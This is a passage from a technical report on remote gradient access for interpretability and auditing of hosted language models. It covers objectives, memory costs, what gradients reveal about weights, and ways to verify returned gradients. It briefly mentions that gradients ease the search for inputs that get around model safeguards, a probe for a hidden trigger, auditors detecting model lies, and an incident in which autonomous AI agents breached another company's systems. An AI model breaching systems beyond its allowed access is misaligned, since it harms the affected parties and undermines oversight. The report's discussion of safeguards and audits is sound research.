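
Running the model twice also relies on both passes giving the same log-probabilities, but small numerical differences can prevent this. In the four-letter example, an error of 0.01 in the log-probability of B changes its derivative from −0.467 to −0.464. This change is harmless for most purposes. The user can detect larger mismatches if the host returns the log-probabilities from both passes.

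### Divergences over the whole vocabulary

A KL divergence depends on the log-probability of every token. When the reference is the clean prediction, the divergence at one position is

Σⱼ pⱼ(clean)·log pⱼ(clean) − Σⱼ pⱼ(clean)·log pⱼ.

The first sum is a constant and the second is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so the interface can in principle express this divergence without a second forward pass. But the weights are large, at 256 MB in the steering-vector example. If the user reversed the direction of the divergence, the weights would also depend on the current prediction, so each update would require transferring this much data each way.

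Computing the full set of log-probabilities can also require a lot of communication between the host's GPUs, because large models often split the vocabulary across several of them. As Together AI's *Loss Functions* explains, each GPU can instead add up its own share of the normalizing term and exchange only the totals, which is enough to compute the loss for a target token without collecting all the logits in one place. For a single prompt of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this saves 512 MB of communication per forward pass.

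Users can approximate the divergence from a short list of tokens, but the obvious method, which rescales the listed tokens' probabilities to sum to 1 and uses them as weights, gives a nonzero gradient even when the current prediction equals the clean one. Suppose the 20 most likely tokens have a total probability of 0.95 in the clean prediction. The gradient then pushes probability from the rest of the vocabulary toward those 20 tokens. A penalty built this way to limit a steering vector's side effects would itself distort the model's predictions.

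A custom loss can avoid this by treating all remaining tokens as a 21st outcome, with a probability of 1 minus the total for the other 20. The divergence over these 21 outcomes has zero gradient when the two predictions match and never exceeds the full divergence, but it can't detect changes among the grouped tokens.

A simpler option would be for the host to offer the full divergence as a built-in loss, so that the user only has to specify which unedited run to compare with.

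### Seed gradients at internal activations

Log-probabilities don't help when the objective is an activation inside the model. For example, Thompson and colleagues' search for prompts that activate a neuron requires the derivative of that neuron's value with respect to the input embeddings.

The host can support this by accepting a seed gradient at any hook point, which generalizes Tinker's procedure. The user computes the seed, the derivative of the objective with respect to the activation at that point, and the host backpropagates it. For one neuron, the seed is 1 at that neuron and 0 everywhere else, which takes only a few bytes to specify. For a probe, like the one Graham and colleagues trained to detect a hidden trigger, the seed is the probe's direction.

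Both objectives are linear, so the seed never changes and one forward pass is enough. Mack and Turner's objective, the squared change in a later layer, is not linear, so the user has to download fresh activations and upload a new seed for every update. A built-in loss for the squared distance between two runs would remove this traffic.

Some objectives combine internal activations with output tokens. Thompson and colleagues subtract a penalty for unlikely text from a neuron's activation. If the host accepts several seeds in one request, a single backward pass can compute the gradient of both terms. Otherwise, the user can request the two gradients separately and add them.

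Seeds at the model's final output also support models that don't produce text. The robot-control models that Wulff and Cangelosi studied output movements, so a service built around token log-probabilities would have nothing to weight. In a language model, a seed at the logits allows raw logits as objectives and covers every loss described above. But the seed has one entry per token in the vocabulary, so weighted log-probabilities are more compact when only a few tokens matter.

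A seed only determines where the backward pass starts. RelP changes the rules the pass follows inside each layer, so a single request with a seed can't reproduce it. In principle, a user could carry out RelP one operation at a time by requesting the gradient across each linear part, applying the altered rule locally and sending the result back as the next seed. The host would need hook points around every normalization layer and activation function, and an 80-layer model would take hundreds of round trips for each prompt.

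Exact second derivatives run into a different obstacle. When the server treats the weights or the seed as constants, it drops the part of the second derivative that comes from the curvature of the user's loss. If f is the square of one log-probability ℓ, its second derivative with respect to an activation entry a is

2ℓ·(∂²ℓ/∂a²) + 2·(∂ℓ/∂a)².

The weighted sum has a constant weight of 2ℓ and gives only the first term. A Hessian-vector product computed this way would therefore be wrong for any objective that isn't linear in the log-probabilities, even if the host supports double differentiation. The client can avoid the error by taking the difference between two ordinary gradients and recomputing the weights for each one.

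### User code on the server

The most flexible option is to let the user's code run next to the model, as the NNsight library does. The code can then define an objective on any activation, alter the backward pass and differentiate twice. It can also reduce the results to a few numbers before sending them back, so the intermediate tensors don't have to cross the network.

Thinking Machines now offers a limited form of this through an early-stage feature in its November 2026 software, described in *ServiceClient*. The feature records the tensor operations in a user's loss function and checks them against a set of rules. The function may use only PyTorch and Python's math library, may not branch on tensor values, and may not use tensors defined outside itself. If the server supports the feature, it receives the recorded function and runs the loss itself. This takes one forward and one backward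 pass, which avoids the extra forward pass and the wait between cycles.

These functions receive only the log-probabilities of the target tokens and any tensors the user supplies, so they can't define an objective on a neuron. The server runs them on one text at a time and then adds up the losses. The four-letter loss can be computed this way, but BiPO's can't, because it depends on the difference between two separate responses. Users can still compute BiPO's loss on the client.

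The table shows what the host would have to accept for the objectives that came up in earlier sections, assuming it returns the gradients.

| Objective | Example | What the host must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of a token or response | Training a soft prompt | Plain cross-entropy |
| Preference between two responses | BiPO | Plain cross-entropy, with the user scaling each gradient |
| Logit difference | The John and Mary task | Weights of either sign, or two cross-entropy requests |
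| Total probability of many tokens | Completing a year | Weights, computed after a first forward pass |
| KL divergence from a reference | EAP-IG on blended inputs | A built-in loss, or weights on the whole vocabulary |
| Activation of a neuron or along a probe | Searching for prompts | A seed at that hook point |
| Change in a later layer | Mack and Turner's steering vectors | A seed at that layer, or a built-in loss |
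| Altered backward rules | RelP and GIM | A built-in option or user code |
| Exact second derivatives | Zhang and Wang's correction | Double differentiation, built in or through user code |

Weighted log-probabilities can therefore express the objectives on output tokens, and seeds can express those on internal activations. The last two rows concern how the host computes gradients, so they also need a built-in option or user code.

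### A flexible loss without the gradients

Tinker can compute the gradient of almost any loss on output tokens, but it never returns that gradient to the user. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* lists gradients among the results of the main training call, but the result type documented in Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* has only three fields: the name of the output format, the outputs of the loss (such as log-probabilities) and training metrics. The gradients stay on the server until a second call uses them to update the adapter.

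A researcher could send Tinker the John and Mary sentence with weights of 1 and −1, and the server would correctly differentiate the logit difference. But it would return only the two log-probabilities, which a forward pass would also provide, and no information about which heads or positions mattered.

The inputs are just as limited. The request types in Thinking Machines' *API Reference* accept token IDs and images but not embedding vectors or edits to activations, so users can't run integrated gradients or train a soft prompt. They can't train a steering vector either, because the adapters change weight matrices and the service has no option to train a bias or an added vector.

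Users can download their trained adapters, so in principle they could infer a gradient from how one update changes the adapter. But this would be a weight gradient, which sums the contributions from all positions. It would also cover only the adapter's narrow matrices, so it would contain even less information than the gradient for the full weight matrix.

Fireworks' compatible service has the same gap. Its documentation describes the client computing "gradients", but these are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the log-probabilities. The client sends them to the server, which runs the backward pass and then updates the weights when the user asks. The server returns only the log-probabilities. Fireworks also offers full-parameter training, in which the server updates all the weights but returns the same values.

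These services already do most of the necessary computation. As the machine-learning researcher Raschka explains, training an adapter in an early layer requires backpropagation through all the layers above it. The server therefore computes gradients at those layers' activations and then discards them. Returning them would require hook points, a way to separate one user's results from the rest of the batch, and enough bandwidth to download them.

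The gap probably exists because these companies built their services for customers who want a trained model. Secrecy doesn't explain it, since Tinker serves models whose weights are public. Thinking Machines' *What's new* lists Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, and describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest model on the service. At two bytes per parameter, Inkling 2 Small takes up about 1.2 TB, so many researchers who are free to download it don't have the hardware to run it. Activation gradients from a service like Tinker would be useful to them.

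### The case for a fixed list

A host that adds gradient access still has reasons to prefer a short list of losses, the most serious being security. Arbitrary code on a machine that holds private model weights might copy them or read other users' data. Even loading a saved Python function can be dangerous, because pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects, can run code when loaded. This is a strong argument against unrestricted user code, but not against accepting log-probability weights or seeds, which are only numbers. Tinker's original design lets users define custom losses without sending their functions to the server.

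The host's second reason is that Tinker's machines process many users' requests together, so one slow loss function could delay everyone in the cycle. With weighted log-probabilities, every request runs the same operations on different numbers, so the host can batch them as easily as ordinary training requests. Seeds at hook points are harder to batch because each user may want the backward pass to start at a different layer. The host could group requests by layer, or start every backward pass at the output and add each seed when the pass reaches its hook point.

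A short list is also easier to test and document, and it prevents some mistakes. Fireworks warns that misaligned weights can silently change the objective, that users sometimes divide by the number of tokens twice, and that a loss with no differentiable link to the log-probabilities produces zero gradients. Tested built-in versions of common losses would help most users avoid these problems. The host can offer them and still accept weights from users who need something else.

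However, reviewing the list gives the host little control over misuse. A user who wants a prompt that makes the model produce dangerous instructions can use plain cross-entropy, which any useful list contains, with those instructions as the target. To catch such requests, the host would have to examine the target tokens and the people sending them. Seeds are harder to examine because the host can't tell what a vector of 8,192 numbers is for by looking at it, so it might reasonably reserve them for approved researchers.

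Fixed lists also lag behind research. An early copy of Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* lists three built-in losses. By November 2026, its *Loss Functions* page listed seven, all designed for training. A researcher with a new attribution objective would have had to use the custom option or wait for the company to add the objective. Thinking Machines asks users to report custom losses that seem generally useful so that it can build them in. This is a sensible way to extend a list, but it works only if users can try a loss before the host approves it.

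## Serving gradients: existing services, cost and disclosure

Commercial training services run backward passes on hosted models but keep the gradients on their servers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded research service, is designed to return them. NDIF hosts models with public weights and runs experiments that researchers write with NNsight, an open-source Python library. A company with private weights would face the same engineering costs as NDIF, plus the risk that gradients reveal information about those weights.

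### Reading a gradient with NNsight

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the two systems because interpretability research was lagging behind the best open models. In their survey of 184 papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Hardware was probably one reason, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory to run.

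The request below is for the gradient of the logit difference in the John and Mary sentence. It follows the pattern in the documentation for NNsight 0.8.4, from November 2026.

```python
with model.trace(sentence, remote=True):
    hidden = model.model.layers[7].output
    hidden.requires_grad_(True)
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    difference = logits[mary] - logits[john]
    with difference.backward():
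        gradient = hidden.grad.save()
```

The second line names the activation, the residual stream after one of the layers. The third tells PyTorch to track that activation. Without this line, PyTorch would have nothing to differentiate with respect to if the host has frozen the weights. The next two lines define the objective, where `mary` and `john` are the IDs of the two tokens. The last two run the backward pass and mark the gradient for return. The code runs on NDIF with `remote=True` and on the user's own machine without it.

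The user has to read activations in the order the model computes them and gradients in the reverse order, because that is how the values become available. The NNsight guide also shows how to overwrite a gradient during the backward pass, as GradDrop requires. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* shows two backward passes with different objectives after one forward pass, so GradDrop's backward passes could share a forward pass.

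Users can also bundle several runs into a "session", which waits in the queue only once. Later runs in a session can use values from earlier ones without downloading them, so a single session could carry out attribution patching and return only the scores. Python loops also work inside sessions, so all 216 updates of a steering vector should fit into one request.

This flexibility requires running the user's code near the model. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, let researchers run arbitrary code, so each user needed a separate copy of the model, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. Their original design for NNsight let many users share one copy by converting each experiment into a graph of tensor operations, which the server inserted into the model's computation. The current version runs the user's Python directly in a separate thread, and the documentation for remote execution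 includes a whitelist of Python modules.

### Whether gradients work remotely

Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, a third-party guide, describes gradient access as "not supported for vLLM or remote execution". This appears to be true of vLLM, a widely used program for serving text generation, but not of remote execution.

Remote gradients are very probably available on NDIF. NNsight's own documentation lists gradients among the things a trace can compute, and describes the same trace as running either locally or on NDIF. In January 2026, NDIF's developers added a section called "Gradients Remotely" to the technical documentation, separate from the section on limitations. Smithery's note may describe an older version, because its sample code reads gradients differently from NNsight's current instructions. However, the remote examples in NNsight's guides return activations and predictions,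 so it makes sense for a new user to try a gradient request on a short prompt first.

NNsight works with vLLM, but only for reading and editing activations. Its design for vLLM lets user code run during three phases: the forward pass, the calculation of the logits and the choice of the next token. None of these is a backward pass, so a host that serves a model this way can offer activations but not gradients.

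NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 models as available with a free key. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J, names the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and offers other models on demand, including checkpoints from partway through training. Neither page lists any model as unavailable for gradients.

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator may use the computing resources. NNsight is available worldwide, so others can run it on their own hardware. NDIF's introductory pages list no separate limit on prompt length or the number of gradient requests, but GPU memory imposes one.

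### Why text-generation systems lack a backward pass

A system that generates text can discard almost everything it computes as soon as the next layer has used it. It keeps only each token's keys and values, because later tokens attend to them. A backward pass needs many of the discarded values.

The 80-layer model from earlier sections shows how much memory this takes. With ordinary MLP layers, it has about 66 billion parameters, which fill 133 GB at two bytes each. For every token and layer, a backward pass to the activations needs:

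- the inputs to the two normalization layers (2 × 8,192 numbers);
- the queries, keys, values and attention output (4 × 8,192);
- the neurons' values before the activation function (32,768).

That comes to 81,920 numbers per token and layer. The table gives the resulting totals for one prompt, in addition to the weights.

| What the host stores | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values only, to generate text | 2.6 GB | 26 GB |
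| Everything for a backward pass, with fused attention code | 13.1 GB | 131 GB |
| The same, plus full tables of attention weights | 23.3 GB | 1,155 GB |
| The residual stream at each layer, recomputing the rest | 1.5 GB | 14.7 GB |

These figures assume that the host freezes the weights. Otherwise, PyTorch also computes a gradient for every weight. These gradients take another 133 GB, and an attribution user would never look at them.

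The extra computation is modest by comparison. With frozen weights, the backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as in Tinker's adapter training. A gradient request on a 1,000-token prompt therefore takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass on a 2,000-token prompt.

The bigger problem is that much of the serving software supports only forward passes. It uses GPU programs, called kernels, that engineers wrote to make those passes fast. Gradients cannot propagate through a kernel that has no matching backward version, so the host has to replace the kernel or write a backward version.

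Quantization causes a similar problem. To save memory, many hosts store each weight in one byte or less, and some also round activations. Rounded weights are harmless in principle because the user doesn't need derivatives with respect to them, though the kernel still has to multiply by them during the backward pass. Rounded activations are more difficult because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere. For example, 2.3 and 2.31 both round to 2, so the derivative at 2.3 is zero, even though raising the input to 3.3 would raise the output to 3. The host can treat rounding as if it had a slope of 1 during the backward pass, but the resulting gradient is an approximation, and the host should disclose this.

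Large models also run on several GPUs at once, each holding part of the weights. The GPUs exchange results at every layer during the forward pass, and the backward pass has to send gradients along the same routes in reverse. PyTorch's distributed autograd supports this by recording the forward computation across machines, which text generation doesn't need.

Batching is less of an obstacle than it might seem. If two users' prompts run in the same batch, the host can add their objectives M₁ and M₂ and run one backward pass. The first user's activation a₁ doesn't affect M₂, so

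∂(M₁ + M₂)/∂a₁ = ∂M₁/∂a₁,

and neither user's gradient contains anything from the other. The difficulty is timing. Text-generation systems add and remove requests from the batch after every token, whereas a gradient request has to keep its stored values until the backward pass has used them. By the figures in the table, it also takes up five times as much memory as a text request of the same length.

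Companies that sell training have mostly avoided these problems by using separate machines for training and generation. Fireworks AI's *core concepts* describes how the user reserves GPUs for a "trainer", which runs the backward passes, and then copies the new weights to the deployment that generates text. Baseten also sends forward and backward operations to a trainer and uses a separate sampler to generate text.

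### Making gradient requests affordable

A company could do the same for research by running a separate copy of the model with full-precision weights and kernels that support both the forward and backward passes. Two 80 GB GPUs would hold the 133 GB of weights and leave 27 GB free, enough for about 2,000 tokens if the host stored everything needed for the backward pass.

Recomputation lets the host fit many more tokens in the same memory. The host saves only the residual stream at each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the host runs that layer forward again to restore the missing values, uses them and discards them. In theory, this raises the limit to about 18,000 tokens, but the practical limit is lower because the software also needs some memory. The total computation rises from the equivalent of about two forward passes to three. The host has to repeat the user's forward edits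 when it recomputes a layer, or it will return gradients for a model without the edits.

Requests that concern only later layers can need even less memory. If a user wants gradients from layer 60 upward, the host can run the first 60 layers as it would for text generation and only then start storing values for the gradient computation. This cuts the stored values to about a quarter.

A cap on prompt length protects other users from a single large request. The cap can be high with fused attention code, because memory then grows in proportion to prompt length. It has to be much lower for requests that need the full tables of attention weights, so the host could set a separate cap for each.

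Sharing one loaded model also saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on NDIF and on their own GPU machine. NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay but avoided loading the weights, and was faster overall for models with at least 3 billion parameters. Activation patching has no backward pass, so these results don't measure the time needed to compute gradients.

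Petals, which splits a model among volunteers' computers, sends activations to the user, who edits them and sends them back. NDIF edits them on the server and was much faster than Petals at activation patching over a connection of about 60 MB per second. At that speed, if the host returned all 1.3 GB of residual-stream gradients for the 80-layer model, the download would take 22 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds if it returned only the finished attribution scores.

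### What gradients disclose

NDIF has little need to keep the weights secret, since anyone with permission from the model's developer can download them. It lets users work on a copy of the parameters so that one user's changes don't affect another's results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt their system without exposing private weights. To do so, a company would have to block direct access to the parameters and restrict what users can save, because code that can return any tensor can return the weights.

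Gradient access also reveals the model's width, which is the length of a residual-stream gradient vector, and its number of layers, which a user can work out from the list of hook points. A host can't easily hide these facts from a user who needs to choose layers and build vectors of the right length.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model. They cite three earlier results:

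- Milli and colleagues (2018) recovered a network's parameters from gradients. Their proof covered networks with one hidden layer and assumed that the user could choose the inputs freely.
- Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021) recovered the weights of a classifier that sat on top of a public language model, so most of the network was already known.
- Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the width and one embedding layer of commercial language models. They used output probabilities and no gradients.

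None of these studies tested what activation gradients reveal about a large transformer. The 2018 result shows that gradients can be enough to reconstruct a small network, although an 80-layer model is a much harder target. The 2024 result covers commercial models, but hosts already take the risk it describes when they return detailed probabilities. Together, these results justify caution but do not show that a user could reconstruct a large model from gradients.

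One set of residual-stream gradients for a 1,000-token prompt contains 655 million numbers, so about 100 such responses contain as many numbers as the model has weights. Finished attribution scores contain only 80,000 numbers per prompt, which reduces the maximum disclosure per request by a factor of about 8,000. Matching the number of weights would then take more than 800,000 responses. Even with as many gradient values as weights, a user couldn't necessarily solve for the weights, because gradients depend on them in a complicated way and repeat much of the same information.

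The hook point also matters, because a gradient taken near the output depends quite directly on the few weights between the activation and the objective. A gradient taken at an early layer mixes the effects of all the later layers. A cautious host could therefore return full gradients at early and middle layers and only finished scores near the output.

Gradients also make it easier to find inputs that get around a model's safeguards. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues caution that this kind of transparency could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. The risk applies to both public and private weights, although someone with enough hardware can already attack a public model this way.

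### Safeguards and the methods they disable

Some safeguards limit what the host returns, and others limit who can ask or how often. Each affects different methods.

| Safeguard | What still works | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Sum gradients over positions | Training a steering vector | Attribution by position, soft prompts, token search |
| Return one score per component | Attribution patching, integrated gradients | Training steering vectors or soft prompts on the client, correcting scores for saturated attention |
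| Return only a ranking | Finding components to patch, shortlisting token swaps | Checking that scores add up, averaging scores over prompts, training any vector |
| Limit the number of backward passes | Attribution on a modest number of prompts | Long training runs and searches |
| Approve users individually | Every method, for approved users | Every method, for everyone else |
| Require on-site work | Every method, if visitors can run code | Work that outlasts the visit or needs outside collaborators |

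The limits on returned values are only as strong as the host's control over the inputs. If users can choose which positions a sum includes, they can select just one and get the gradient at that position. If they can choose the direction that the host multiplies by the gradient, they can get any single entry. Researchers have good reasons to want both choices, so the host should also count how many numbers each user has received.

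If the server trained steering vectors, users could still run optimization under strict limits on returned values, because they would never see the gradients. Returning the finished vector also discloses some information, but the vector contains only 8,192 numbers for a whole training run.

A provider could also add random noise to the gradients. This would barely affect rankings of components with clearly different scores, but it would ruin curvature estimates based on the difference between two nearly equal gradients, for the same reason that rounding to bfloat16 does.

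Query limits hit some methods much harder than others. Suppose the host allows 1,000 backward passes a day and counts each batch as one pass:

- Attribution patching could cover 1,000 prompts a day.
- GradDrop, at 80 passes per prompt, could cover 12.
- A steering-vector run of 216 updates would finish within the day.
- Integrated gradients on one component at a time would need a day and a half for a single prompt.
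- The search for prompts that activate a neuron, at 2,400 passes, would take more than two days.
- A soft-prompt run of 30,000 updates would take a month.

A limit meant to prevent users from reconstructing the weights could therefore stop soft-prompt research while leaving attribution mostly unaffected. Limiting how many numbers the service returns would be more precise. For a soft prompt of 20 vectors, the service returns 164,000 numbers per update, or about 4.9 billion over 30,000 updates, which is fewer than eight full sets of residual-stream gradients contain.

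Approving users leaves the research methods unchanged. Charnock and colleagues suggest combining approval with nondisclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each evaluator needs, and logs of what each person did. These measures discourage misuse and make it easier to trace, but they can't undo a leak. They also take staff time, and the companies may have few people experienced in setting them up. Technical alternatives such as secure enclaves, which process data in a protected part of a computer, are not yet efficient enough for large computations. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

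On-site work lets the host supervise the most sensitive requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing some information only to part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An auditor could then work with raw gradients and leave with only the conclusions. Outside researchers would have trouble checking those conclusions because they couldn't repeat the experiment.

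Researchers who work on-site may still have no access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the investigation that followed a breach of Hugging Face's systems by autonomous OpenAI agents. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach or compute its gradients, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

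### Gradients in access frameworks

Bucknall and Trager's 2023 taxonomy treats gradients as one way of inspecting a model, while Charnock and colleagues sort access by depth. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs. Grey-box access also lets evaluators see log-probabilities, logits, input embeddings and neuron activations, and fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access adds gradients and lets evaluators change internal states and fine-tune with a custom loss function.

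Under this classification, an evaluator with grey-box access could compute a steering vector by averaging activations but couldn't add it to the model, because that would change an internal state. Attribution patching would need white-box access even if the host returned only a ranking of layers. The categories describe what the evaluator can access, so they don't distinguish a host that returns 655 million gradient entries from one that returns 80 scores.

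Tinker also shows that a service can offer some kinds of white-box access without others. It supports fine-tuning with custom losses, which Charnock and colleagues place at the white-box level, but returns no gradients. An access agreement should therefore explicitly list gradients, the hook points, and the form in which the host will return the gradients, because the label "white-box" doesn't specify any of these.

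Charnock and colleagues link their access levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. They match white-box access to the code's category of "more innovative" processes, and suggest it for models with a large jump in capabilities or when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. They therefore place gradient access beyond current best practice and the state of the art.

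A short access period can restrict research as much as the type of access. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough for attribution on many prompts, but it leaves little time for the searches over layers and settings that steering vectors need, or for finding out why a soft prompt failed to train.

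Whether gradients are worth the cost and risk depends on how much they help. Goyal and colleagues have made the most systematic measurements of how much access in general helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. Higher levels added the logits, then the hidden layers one at a time from last to first.

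| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
| Detecting whether a developer swapped in the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first hidden layer of access |

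Once the auditor had access to one layer, access to more layers did little to improve lie detection. On kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on, more access sometimes made results worse, while more computing power kept helping. Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes use one resource in place of another, such as more queries instead of deeper access.

These results don't measure the value of gradients, because the deepest level of access in the study is activations. They also don't cover auditors who edit activations and observe the effect. The third task suggests that an auditor may do well with activations alone when checking whether a model is lying, but finding which part of the input caused a decision is a different problem. The *Pando* experiment with hidden decision rules is closer to that problem, and there ordinary gradients gave the auditing agent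 a small advantage.

Goyal and colleagues also contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have extensive access inside a company, with a larger group of independent auditors, who have much less. Both leading US developers now have embedded evaluators. Anthropic gives six staff members of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). OpenAI's program includes METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

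Employee-like access may not include gradients, since many employees of an AI company can read internal documents and query unreleased models but can't run a backward pass on them. If embedded evaluators can run their own code on a research copy of the model, they could use every method described so far without the company building a public gradient service. Their findings would still depend on tools and models that other researchers can't access.

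## Checking that returned gradients are right

A wrong gradient looks much like a right one, because both are long lists of plausible numbers. A researcher who can't read the server's code can still catch most mistakes by comparing the gradients with how the model's output changes under forward edits, which takes a few extra requests.

Sending the same request several times at the start shows how much noise to allow for when checking gradients. Some noise is normal because the order of additions affects the result. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), the same calculation can therefore give slightly different numbers in a different batch, on another processor or in another PyTorch release. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the most likely token had a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage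 points when models ran in bfloat16 at various batch sizes and on different GPUs.

### Nudging an activation

The most direct test is to move an activation slightly in both directions, rerun the model each time and compare the change in the objective with the gradient's prediction. For a nudge of size h along a direction u, the measured slope is

(M(a + hu) − M(a − hu)) / 2h,

which should match the dot product of the returned gradient with u. PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) describes the same formula as the library's standard test of its own derivatives.

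The result of the check depends on the size of the nudge. In the two-step version of the small example, M = 6·b₁²·b₂, and the gradient at (1, 1) is (12, 6). Increasing both entries by the same small amount should therefore raise M by about 18 times that amount. Suppose the host returns M in bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 0.03125 between 4 and 8.

| Nudge h | Returned M at +h | Returned M at −h | Measured slope |
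|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6.03125 | 5.96875 | 31.25 |
| 0.01 | 6.1875 | 5.8125 | 18.75 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 4.375 | 18.125 |
| 1 | 48 | 0 | 24 |

Without rounding, the formula would give 18 + 6h², where h is the size of the nudge and 18 is the true slope. With the smallest nudge, both values round to 6, so the slope appears to be zero. With the largest, rounding has no effect, but M curves so much over the distance that the formula gives 24, which is a third too high.

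A nudge of about 0.1 works best here. If the host returned M as a four-byte number, a nudge of 0.003 would bring the slope within 0.001 of the right answer. In a real model, the user can try several nudge sizes and look for a range where the slope stays nearly constant. The edited activation also needs enough precision, or rounding will erase the nudge.

The default nudge in PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck* is 0.000001, which suits eight-byte numbers. For four-byte numbers, an answer in the forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?* recommends 0.001 or 0.0001, but even 0.001 can be too small. In another thread, *Gradients are different on single and double precision*, a user got slopes of −1.95, 0, 1.95 and 1.95 where the backward pass gave −0.48, 1.30, 2.96 and 1.12. All four slopes are multiples of 1.95, and rounding would produce this pattern if the loss were in the tens of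 thousands. This test therefore works better with a small objective, such as a logit difference of 3, than with a loss summed over thousands of values.

Testing every entry of the residual-stream gradients for the 80-layer model would take 1.3 billion runs. PyTorch has a faster version that tests one random direction in two runs. But in 8,192 dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically about 90 times smaller than the slope along the gradient, so noise can hide it.

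Moving along the returned gradient gives a stronger signal but can't reveal missing entries. If the true gradient is (3, 6) and the service returns (3, 0), moving along (3, 0) changes M at exactly the predicted rate. Moving along (1, 1) reveals the error, because the predicted rate is 3 and the true rate is 9. It is best to test both the returned gradient's direction and others.

### Doubling the objective and adding up the path

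Doubling the objective must double every entry of the gradient. If it doesn't, the host may be limiting the gradient's norm, as training code often does, or adding a gradient left over from an earlier call.

Multiplying the objective by a large factor, such as 1,000, can reveal gradients that were too small for the number format. Float16, a two-byte format with a narrower range than bfloat16, rounds numbers much below 0.00000006 to zero. If zero gradients become ordinary values after scaling, the format had rounded them to zero.

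The test also works with a squared objective. A code example from NDIF differentiates the sum of the logits, S, and then S², and checks only that the two gradients differ. A much stricter check is that every entry of the second gradient equals 2S times the matching entry of the first, as the chain rule requires.

A gradient that is 500 times too small still doubles when the objective doubles, so this test can't detect a wrong scale. Integrated gradients can, because the scores must add up to the total change in the objective. For the patch from (2, 1) to (3, 1.5) in M = 3·a₁·a₂, that total is 7.5. If the server ignored the edits and returned the gradient at (2, 1) every time, the scores would add up to 6 however many steps the user took. If the gap between the sum of the scores and the total shrinks as the user adds steps, it only means the user started with too few steps.

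The total compares large changes in M, so rounding affects it less than it affects the nudge test. But errors in individual scores can cancel in the total, so a researcher should run both tests.

### Comparing with a local run

NNsight code runs both locally and on NDIF, so a researcher can run the same request in both places on a small open-weight model, with the same weights and number format, and compare the gradients position by position. If every entry differs by the same factor, the two sides probably scale the objective differently. If the gradients match after a shift of several positions, one side has added tokens. A company that serves only private models could host one open-weight model on the same software so that outsiders can run this test.

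This comparison also checks which model the host is running. The nudging, doubling and path tests show only that the gradients match the model that produced the output, so they would all pass if the host had substituted an older version.

A match on a small model doesn't guarantee correct gradients on a large one. When a model spans several GPUs, each may compute only part of a gradient, and the server has to add the parts together. A test on a single GPU can't check that step, so the nudge test is still necessary on the large model.

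### Comparing with real patches

The last test is to patch the components with the highest attribution scores, along with a few random ones, and compare the real effects with the scores. Even with correct gradients, the two won't match perfectly. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching identified 95% of the 20 most important heads in GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, but only 70% of the top five on the year-completion task. A service that does much worse on the same model and task probably has a fault.

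A correct gradient can still predict the effect of a large patch badly. For example, the real effect of the repeated-name head in GPT-2 was 4.4 times as large as its score. The curvature-based reliability score can flag such cases, and the user can also distinguish them from faulty gradients by shrinking the patch. The table shows the result of shrinking the patch (1, 0.5) in the small example.

| Share of the patch applied | Predicted effect | Real effect | Real ÷ predicted |
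|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.615 | 1.025 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.06015 | 1.0025 |

The ratio approaches 1, so the gradient is right and the full patch is too large for a linear approximation to be accurate. If the ratio approached 500 instead, the host would probably have averaged over 500 tokens.

### How common faults show

| Fault | What the user sees | How to confirm it |
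|---|---|---|
| The tensor is cut off from the backward pass | No gradient, or zero everywhere | Nudge the tensor and see whether the objective changes |
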